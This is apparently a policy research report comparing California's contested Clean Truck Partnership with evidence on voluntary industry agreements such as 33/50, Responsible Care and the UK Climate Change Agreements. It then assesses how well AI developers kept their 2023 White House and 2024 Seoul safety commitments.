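On August 7, 2025, the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International, telling them to stop complying with the partnership immediately. On August 10, those three companies and Paccar told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the partnership had become unenforceable when Trump signed the resolutions, and that each company would decide independently what to sell. The FTC closed its antitrust investigation after manufacturers committed not to enforce the partnership, according to Tank Transport's *Feds vs. State Showdown in California Truck Emissions Standards* (2025). On August 11, the four companies sued the board and Newsom in federal court in California.

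The truck makers said they were caught in the crossfire between two governments, and FleetOwner's *Truck OEMs want to leave CARB's Clean Truck Partnership* (2025) quoted their complaint that they were "in an impossible position". California did want them to honour the agreement, while the Justice Department wanted them to abandon it. But federal pressure probably doesn't explain the whole decision. The Justice Department's letters contained no threat of a fine or other penalty, and Paccar sued too, although it mentioned no such letter in its evidence to the court. The industry had opposed the standards for years, and the federal demand also gave it a way to escape them.

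The industry also accused California of breaking its side of the deal. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the trade association and Daimler considered the partnership no longer viable because of how the board had amended its zero-emission truck rule. The board said the amendments supported its commitments.

The federal government asked to join the truck makers' suit three days after they filed it, and the court agreed on August 20. The government also moved to join the Illinois case. Adam Gustafson, who led the Justice Department's environmental division, said California was attempting to undermine federal law, whether it called the arrangement an agreement, a contract, a partnership or a mandate.

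On August 25, California began allowing manufacturers to seek approval for their trucks under the disputed standards, the state's previous standards or the EPA's. However, the board reserved the right to enforce the disputed standards later if a court struck down the resolutions, possibly including for trucks already sold.

### Can a contract replace a waiver?

The central legal question is whether a state can obtain by contract what federal law stops it from requiring by regulation. The truck makers and the Justice Department argued that it cannot. The Clean Air Act forbids states to "attempt to enforce" vehicle standards without a waiver, and the partnership committed companies to meet those standards. In their view, such an agreement is another way to enforce them.

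The Justice Department added that the truck makers had signed "under threat of enforcement of the very regulations that federal law preempts". In economic theory, the threat of regulation gives firms a reason to sign voluntary agreements, but that threat may count against the deal in court if the regulator had no authority to carry it out. The argument is weaker for the rules that once had waivers than for the 2036 requirement. But the Congressional Review Act treats a cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect, which helps the truck makers.

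California mainly argues that the resolutions were unlawful because the waivers were never rules that Congress could cancel in this way. By June 2026, Law360 reported, it was also arguing that Congress and the administration had violated the separation of powers and principles of federalism. In its contract suit, it treated the partnership as an ordinary bargain in which the companies made promises in return for rule changes. The state also showed the federal court that the EPA runs its own voluntary partnerships, including one for fireplaces, presumably to show that an agreement with a regulator need not be a regulation.

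The truck makers also argued that the promise not to challenge California's standards violated their freedom of speech. They called the partnership an "underground regulation", meaning a rule an agency imposes without following the procedure that state law requires. They later offered to drop their state-law claims.

### California sues for breach

On October 27, 2025, California sued the same four companies in state court in Alameda County. It asked for specific performance, a court order that makes a party do what it promised. The California Air Resources Board argued in its complaint that money could not make up for the loss of cleaner trucks, and that the companies had made clear they did not intend to meet their sales commitments, whether or not each had broken one yet.

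According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America, LLC*, if the court would not order the truck makers to keep their agreement, California wanted the contract cancelled, damages for failing to act in good faith, and reliance damages, which would repay what the state had spent because it trusted the promise. Cancellation might have helped little because the state had already changed its rules.

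E&E News' *California sues truck-makers for breaching zero-emission sales agreement* reported that California had a better chance of winning in state court, because a state judge might see a contract dispute while a federal judge was more likely to see a conflict between state and federal law. But California sued four days before the federal court was due to hear the truck makers' request for an injunction, and the suit badly weakened the state's position in that court.

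### The October 2025 ruling

The truck makers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a party while a case continues. They had to show that they would probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that an order would be fair and in the public interest, and that there were at least "serious questions" about whether California's actions were legal. That last test is easier than proving that they would probably win. Judge Dena Coggins granted part of their request on October 31.

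| What the truck makers challenged | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of California standards | No injunction | Companies could sell trucks that met EPA standards, so they faced no immediate harm |
| The board's notices and Newsom's order | No injunction | The first notice was out of date, and the harm from the others was speculative |
| The Clean Truck Partnership | Injunction | California was trying to enforce it in state court |
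| Limits on free speech | No separate injunction | The companies made no case against Newsom's order, and the partnership was already blocked |

California had argued that the partnership could not harm companies that had already renounced it. Coggins accepted that this might once have had some weight, but wrote that the state's arguments "now ring hollow" because it had just asked another court to force the companies to comply. That suit for breach gave the companies the evidence of harm they needed. It also covered the 2036 requirement, which had never had a waiver, so she found that California was clearly trying to enforce at least one pre-empted standard.

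The order stops California from enforcing the partnership, or threatening to, while the case continues. Coggins specified that this includes asking the Alameda court for specific performance, but she did not mention the state's fallback claims for money. She also did not decide whether Congress had acted lawfully or whether federal law pre-empts the whole partnership. She rejected most of the companies' claims and left the board's certification programme in place, and the board said it was pleased with both outcomes in FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*.

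### Why the carmakers stayed and the truck makers left

The biggest difference was probably what each company could expect if it left. A new president took office five months after the carmakers signed their contracts, and the EPA restored California's waiver in 2022. A carmaker that broke its contract would then have risked facing the state's stricter original rules. Leaving became more attractive for the truck makers after they signed. By late August 2025, they could sell trucks in California that met only federal standards, with some risk of penalties later if the state won in court.

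The carmakers' contracts might not have survived the same conditions. California signed them in August 2020, when it had no waiver for its greenhouse-gas standards for cars, so a company could have argued that federal law pre-empted the contracts too. No carmaker asked a court to decide this, though one might have if Trump had won a second term in 2020.

The truck makers had also promised more than the carmakers. The car framework set moderate targets that ended with the 2026 model year and let companies build one fleet for the whole country. The truck agreement tied companies to California's own standards, including a switch to selling only zero-emission trucks 13 years after they signed. The size of the cost they wanted to avoid is unclear. In court, Daimler put its internal cost of obtaining California's certification at no less than $3.6 million for the 2026 model year, and International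 cited tens of millions of dollars for design, development and testing. Those figures cover the state's certification process and would not include the much larger change to an all-electric product range.

The order in which the two sides kept their commitments may also have mattered. California says it kept its commitments to the truck makers, and it publishes the dates. If that is right, the truck makers had already received much of what they bargained for by 2025, and the state had little left to withhold. The carmakers' benefits lasted as long as their contracts, so a carmaker that left early could have lost its extra flexibility in meeting the targets.

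Federal pressure on the truck makers in 2025 was much heavier than it had been on the carmakers. The carmakers faced an antitrust investigation that ended before they signed. The truck makers faced one too, along with letters telling them to stop complying, three resolutions of Congress and a federal government that joined their lawsuit. Even so, two of the truck deal's signatories, Cummins and Ford, did not join the suit. Ford, which signed both deals, sells mostly cars and lighter trucks, so it may have had less at stake than companies that specialise in heavy ones.

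The wording of the contracts mattered less than it might seem. The car contracts settled a dispute and set their own targets, while the truck agreement listed state regulations and required companies to meet them, which made it easier for the Justice Department to call the agreement regulation under another name. The promise to comply whatever happened in court was meant to protect California if it lost its authority, but once it did, the promise looked like an attempt to get around the loss. A penalty clause would have made leaving more expensive, but it would not have addressed the argument that federal law pre-empted the deal.

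### Where the two agreements stand

The car contracts are nearly over because they cover no model year after 2026. The federal government has also renewed its attack on the standards behind them. In June 2026, the EPA reclassified four older California waivers as rules so that Congress could cancel them too. They include the waiver for the car standards disputed in 2019, and one dates from 2009. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the plan on September 2, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

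In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia harshly criticized what she described as a deliberate effort "to tell Congress one thing while operating differently elsewhere". Her order protects only the four older waivers and does not restore those that Congress cancelled in 2025. A separate federal suit seeks to have California's older car standards declared invalid under fuel economy law.

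California's challenge to the 2025 resolutions has gone less well. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of the state's claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court decision, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. One obstacle is that the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it. If California won, it could regain its authority over truck emissions and the partnership would be easier to defend, but the 2036 requirement would still lack a waiver.

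The truck makers' own case is undecided. On April 1, 2026, they and the federal government asked for judgment without a trial, and California did the same on June 1, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*, which listed no ruling on those requests in mid-November. California's breach-of-contract suit is also unresolved, and the October 2025 injunction remains in force until the federal case ends or the court changes it.

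## Have negotiated deals changed company behaviour in other industries?

Negotiated deals have changed what companies do in some industries, but usually by less than the companies' own results suggest. In the best-studied programmes, most signatories cut their pollution or met their targets. But when researchers estimated what the same companies would have done without a deal, they often found that much of the improvement had other causes.

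### Would the companies have improved anyway?

The effect of signing a deal is hard to measure because companies choose whether to sign. Suppose signatories cut their emissions by 40 percent while other companies cut theirs by 30 percent. The deal may have caused the difference, or the signatories may have been companies that would have cut more anyway. A company that already plans to close its dirtiest plant, for instance, has a good reason to sign because it can keep the promise without doing anything extra. This problem, called selection bias, can also hide a real effect if companies with little interest in improving join for the publicity.

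Researchers can reduce the bias by matching each signatory with a similar company that did not sign and comparing how much each changed after the deal began. They can also look for an eligibility rule that excluded some companies for reasons unrelated to their plans.

Even a careful comparison of companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that refused can miss an effect on both groups. In 2007, Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join a voluntary programme called Tox-Minus. Fifty-three plants joined, nine of them without a formal invitation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) found that an invitation led to a significant fall in a plant's air emissions whether or not the plant joined. They had suggested that companies might expect compulsory cuts if the programme failed, a threat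 that would apply to every large polluter.

### Europe's carmakers miss their target

In 1998, the European carmakers' trade association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The average for all new cars sold in the European Union fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70 percent of the way to the target.

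The carmakers made their promise collectively, so no single company had its own target. The Commission had warned that it would propose a law if the industry failed, but the law came eleven years after the promise. Regulation 443/2009 set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and charged a penalty for every gram above it.

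The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. Fuel prices, car taxes and the economy also changed, so this does not prove that the law worked and the promise failed. Some of the later improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests, as the gap between official results and emissions on the road widened. But the carmakers missed a target they had helped to choose, and the regulation fixed two obvious weaknesses of the deal by making each company responsible and imposing a financial penalty for failure.

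### Britain's energy agreements and the tax they softened

British manufacturers easily beat the targets in their Climate Change Agreements, yet the agreements seem to have achieved less than the tax they partly replaced. In April 2001, the UK began taxing business energy use through the Climate Change Levy, which added about 15 percent to a typical company's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could avoid 80 percent of the tax if they accepted a negotiated target for energy use or carbon emissions. The government originally made agreements with 44 industrial sectors, and plants then took on their own targets, individually or in groups.

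By 2002, the sectors reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, almost twice what they had promised for 2010. The share of participants that met their targets rose from 88 percent in the first two-year period to 99 percent in the third.

Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, gave several reasons to think that the targets were too easy:

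- The targets required energy efficiency to improve by an average of 11 percent between 2000 and 2010. The government assumed that it would improve by only 4.8 percent without the agreements, but other forecasts put the figure at 9.5 or even 11.5 percent.
- Sectors could choose their own starting year. More than two thirds chose one before 2000, so they could count savings they had already made.
- A plant that missed its target kept the discount if its sector as a whole succeeded. About 250 participants benefited from this in 2004.

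Martin and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour by comparing plants that had agreements with plants that paid the full tax. A simple comparison would have been misleading because larger and more energy-intensive plants were more likely to sign, as perhaps were plants that expected to use less energy. They therefore relied on the eligibility rule, which let a plant sign only if it carried out an activity covered by an older pollution law, however much energy it used. Makers of glass containers could sign, for example, but recyclers of glass containers could not, although both use a lot of energy. Before the tax began, eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends.

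The main sample covered 6,886 plants, and a smaller one of 1,079 had detailed fuel data. Martin and colleagues estimated that paying the full tax, compared with having an agreement, reduced energy spending as a share of output by about 18 percent and electricity use by about 23 percent. They found no significant effect on jobs, output or plant closures, although the government had offered the discount for agreements to protect British competitiveness. By one estimate, the discount cost £366 million in tax revenue in 2003.

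The study compares the agreements with a tax, not with the absence of any policy, so the agreements may still have achieved something. Some earlier researchers thought they had helped by making managers notice cheap ways to save energy. A Danish study of a similar policy also found that agreements improved energy efficiency, but it did not fully account for companies' reasons for signing. Still, the British government gave companies a valuable discount in return for targets that most of them would probably have met anyway.

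### The 33/50 programme and its disputed results

The EPA's 33/50 programme has prompted one of the longest-running debates about whether voluntary programmes work. In 1991, the agency began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed and received publicity and certificates. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and did not penalise those that refused or dropped out.

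The country met the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early, but there were other reasons for releases to fall. In *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) pointed out that an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86 percent during the programme, compared with 40 percent for the other 15. Companies also expected stricter air-pollution rules. And because the EPA measured progress from 1988, they could take credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed.

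US law requires plants to report their releases of these chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers could also track companies that never joined. Between 1991 and 1995, participating companies cut their releases by 41.8 percent, while companies that were invited but did not join cut theirs by 30.4 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused that difference. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Only 126 of the plants had made their own commitment. Those plants cut their releases by 46.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the rest. After adjusting for other influences, Vidovic and Khanna found that the programme had no statistically significant effect. This is a narrow test, since a parent company's promise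 could have affected all of its plants. But they also found no significant effect in a larger sample of 8,583 plants that included companies outside the programme.

*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that participating plants reduced their releases significantly faster than others. Bi and Khanna also argued that studies of whole companies understate the effect. In their earlier draft, the participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of these had joined, so treating every plant as a participant would dilute any change at those that took part.

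That does not settle the matter, because Vidovic and Khanna also used data on individual plants. When they applied an approach like Bi and Khanna's to their own data, they found weak evidence that participation was associated with slightly higher releases. Because the result changes so much with the data and the method, it gives little reason for confidence in similar programmes.

Several of the more favourable studies suggest that ordinary regulation played a role. According to Griffiths and colleagues, these studies found that companies that inspectors had visited before the programme were more likely both to join and to cut their releases. The programme had no penalties, but these companies had other reasons to stay on good terms with the EPA.

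### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry wrote the programme itself rather than negotiating it with a government, but it is still useful evidence of what happens when an industry promises to behave better and nobody punishes the companies that don't.

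Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for instance, without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any for breaking the codes when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

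King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

Larger companies, better-known companies and those that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. The slower improvement was statistically significant in some models, but not in the one that best allowed for permanent differences between plants. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

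The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than its members. A trade association could still truthfully have presented the overall fall as progress under the programme. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

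They thought membership could also work as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which companies follow a code, a careless company gets the same good reputation as a careful one. The industry was trying to protect that shared reputation, which it could do by changing what people thought as well as by polluting less.

### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

Researchers evaluating the Public Health Responsibility Deal had no good comparison group, so they asked directly whether companies had promised anything new. The Department of Health launched the deal in March 2011. Businesses and other organisations could choose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and 781 had signed up by April 2015. *Public health responsibility deal*, the government's description, said the pledges were not meant to replace government action.

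Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, studied four of the eight alcohol pledges. Each organisation had published a plan for keeping its pledges. Pairs of researchers read the plans separately, judged whether the deal could have caused each promised action, and then compared their answers. Of 432 actions, they judged that:

- 65 percent had already happened or were already under way.
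- 24 percent might have resulted from the deal.
- 11 percent probably did result from it.

The method depends on judgement, but the researchers took companies' statements at face value, which would tend to make the deal look more effective than it was. The labelling pledge mostly repeated an earlier promise. In 2007 the alcohol industry had agreed to put much of the same information on bottles and cans, and it had largely done so before the deal began.

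A pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol in drinks had more influence. The researchers thought the deal probably caused 36 percent of the plans companies made under it and might have caused another 43 percent. But many companies launched or promoted weaker drinks without weakening their existing ones, so it is unclear whether people drank less alcohol. Reporting also got worse. The share of signatories that submitted a progress report fell from 92 percent in 2013 to 75 percent in 2014, and about 14 percent of the 2014 reports were identical to the previous year's.

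The food pledges did little better. In *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) judged that 37 percent of the actions were clearly under way already and another 37 percent possibly were. The pledges also left out the measures with the strongest evidence of improving diets, including changes to food prices and limits on marketing.

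### Deals with better results

The Dutch energy covenants are probably the most encouraging example of negotiated agreements with government. In the 1990s, Dutch industries signed long-term agreements to improve their energy efficiency by about 20 percent between 1989 and 2000, and overall they slightly exceeded that target. Rietbergen, Farla and Blok estimated in 2002 that the agreements and their supporting policies produced between a quarter and a half of the energy savings. That is a substantial effect, but the rest of the savings would probably have happened anyway.

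Under the Dutch agreements, companies drew up their own energy-saving plans and reported every year to a government agency, which also offered technical advice. Subsidies reduced the cost of new equipment, and the authorities could also use environmental permits to press companies that did not cooperate. The subsidies and permits make it difficult to tell how much effect the promises themselves had.

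Nuclear power is a closer parallel to an industry in which one accident could hurt every company. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and share safety lessons. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

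INPO could rely on a powerful regulator. It twice gave its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival. However, Rees's evidence comes from a case study that lacks a comparison with similar companies outside the programme.

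A study described by Griffiths and colleagues found that American states' pollution-prevention programmes lowered the average plant's yearly toxic releases by 10 to 15 percent, judging by plants in states without such programmes. In a federal programme for metal finishers, participants did no better than non-participants at first but improved more in later years. The threat of regulation helped explain the cuts by both groups.

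Britain's programme to reduce salt in food, which began in the early 2000s, is a useful contrast with the Responsibility Deal. It combined voluntary recipe changes with a public-awareness campaign, and average salt intake fell by 16 percent. Nobody knows how much of that fall came from the companies' promises, but officials could at least measure intake.

### What reviews of the evidence have found

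In 2003, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed voluntary approaches to environmental policy. It concluded that companies had met most of the targets, but that few programmes had clearly improved the environment beyond what would have happened anyway. It also doubted that the programmes were a cheap way to reduce pollution.

Later findings vary more but do not overturn that conclusion. Griffiths and colleagues, in a 2016 summary of American programmes, called the evidence on national programmes mixed. Some participants improved more than other companies, but those in a federal greenhouse-gas registry increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs. Companies in another climate programme improved at first, but the gains disappeared after one or two years. An evaluation soon after signing could therefore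 make a deal look better than it is.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

The more successful programmes had several features in common, but only some of them would be easy to reproduce with frontier AI developers.

Before signing a deal with AI developers, a government can check whether a proposed commitment goes beyond existing plans by comparing it with each developer's published safety policy and current practice. Anything a developer already does may be worth writing down, since the developer could otherwise stop doing it, but the government should not make concessions to get it. Officials would also need to ask about unpublished plans. The same comparison may also be the best way to evaluate a deal afterwards, because too few companies work at the frontier for a researcher to find thousands of similar non-signatories, as King and Lenox did.

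Results are much harder for outsiders to measure in AI. Critics of 33/50 and Responsible Care could assess those programmes only because the law required plants to report their releases, whether or not they had joined. No similar public record shows how carefully AI companies test or protect their models. A government can check whether a developer gave evaluators access, how long they had and whether an auditor visited, but those are measures of effort. Members of Responsible Care also committed to making an effort, and they did not improve faster than non-members. Tests of the models come closer to measuring results, although a model that passes known tests may still be dangerous in other ways.

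Imposing consequences on each company is easier with frontier developers than it was with European carmakers because there are few of them. A government can give each developer its own obligations and withhold a benefit from one that breaks them. The details matter, however. Under the British agreements, a plant could miss its target and still keep its tax discount because other companies in its sector had done well.

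**A regulator or a credible threat behind the deal.** The federal government has less leverage over AI developers than over nuclear operators. CAISI can test models, but it does not license them as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a bad result does not automatically stop a release. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which describes King's research, says that pressure from campaign groups can also discipline companies. It adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and have a way to write new rules as circumstances change. AI developers would need a way to update the rules more than most industries would, because a test written for one generation of models may be of little use for the next.

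Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but AI companies compete intensely to release better models. An electricity company usually kept its customers when it shut a reactor for repairs, while an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. The nuclear industry's success is therefore weaker evidence for AI than the similar number of companies might suggest.

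## What did AI companies promise in 2023 and 2024, and did they keep it?

The largest AI developers kept most of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, judging by what they have published. Smaller signatories have published much less evidence that they kept theirs, and hardly any company has disclosed much about how it protects its models from theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies went further and promised not to develop a model at all if they could not make it safe enough. By late 2025, eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had still not published the safety policy they had promised, and several leading developers have weakened their promises to stop development.

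### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies made the 2023 commitments that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September, the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The July list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises:

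1. Test major new models by having staff and outside experts try to make them do harm, a practice called red-teaming. The tests had to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models copying themselves, and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
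3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies would limit access to staff who needed it and set up a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that audio or images came from AI.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on society.
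7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company either publishes a report on a new model or it doesn't, but it is hard to prove that a company has failed to "work toward" sharing information. None of the companies promised to hold back a model that did badly in testing, or to let the government test it.

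The promises also had limits. Companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The July version applied its promises about particular models only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others as examples of that frontier. These promises therefore required nothing new for models already on the market. Read literally, they also let a company release a new model without testing it if a competitor already had a better one.

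That wording would have made little sense for Adobe or Salesforce, which were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". It was looser in other ways too, since companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their contracts could limit what they shared.

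The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement.

### How the companies scored

The most thorough check on compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which divided the eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, an insider-threat programme and limits on staff access.

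Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). No other company scored above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra two months explained the gap, since both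 groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They thought it more likely that the promises suited the first group's business better.

Results on individual indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports uses its models are not suited to | 15 |
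| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that received credit for sharing non-public information with government, because they signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

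Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on model-weight security, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none earned all three points. Rewards for reporting flaws had the second-lowest score among the results that Wang and colleagues highlighted, at 34 percent, with eight companies at zero. The low score is surprising because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

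Content marking had the highest average score, 92 percent, but mostly because companies that made no audio or images automatically received full marks. The other eight companies averaged 84 percent, and one of them, Apple, scored zero.

### What a low score can and cannot show

A low score shows that a company had not published enough evidence that it kept its promises, not that it broke them. Only the sixth promise clearly required public reports on models, so a company could run an excellent insider-threat programme and still score zero if it published nothing about it. It might have good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

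Some low scores also reflect a poor match between the promise and the company. Several signatories developed few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

High scores can mislead too. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The overall score also counts every indicator equally. Seven of the 30 concern public reporting and only three concern model weights, so a company that writes thorough reports can outscore one that protects its model weights better.

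The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything, the same problem that made the environmental programmes hard to evaluate. Every company described what its models could do, but companies that want customers do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done and whether they would have done it without it.

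An earlier check, based on different evidence, found a similar pattern. In July 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and reporting to the public. Both checks relied on the companies' own accounts, so neither could show whether the companies had done what they said.

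### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. Unlike the 2023 signatories, the new group included developers from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Nine of the original sixteen had already made the eight White House commitments. The new text listed all eight as current best practice, so these nine companies were repeating them to two more governments.

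The main addition was a safety framework, a published policy for dealing with severe risks. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before releasing them
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds
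- decide in advance what to do if a model reached one.

Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This was a much bigger promise than any in the 2023 list, under which a company could release a model even after testing it and reporting that it was dangerous. However, each company would set its own thresholds, consulting governments "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether a model had crossed one. The text also allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

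### Who published a safety framework

The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, rated the signatories' policies in a public tracker. In a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, it praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons and cyberattacks but urged the signatories to follow through.

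By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on its list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research centre. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories as having no published framework, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

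Some companies' frameworks left out part of what they had promised in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere had neither. So fewer than a third of the signatories had published a policy that clearly reflected the promise to stop.

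Even the more complete frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording was often too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

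The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a broader and more recent assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. On "existential safety", which covers preparations for severe AI failures, no company did better than D+, and six failed. xAI and Mistral, which both signed the Seoul commitments, failed overall, as did China's DeepSeek.

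The index rates companies on what experts consider good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades are averages of expert opinion and that nobody audited the companies.

### Google and the missing Gemini report

The best-known accusation that a company broke these promises concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on March 25, 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this violated both the White House and Seoul commitments.

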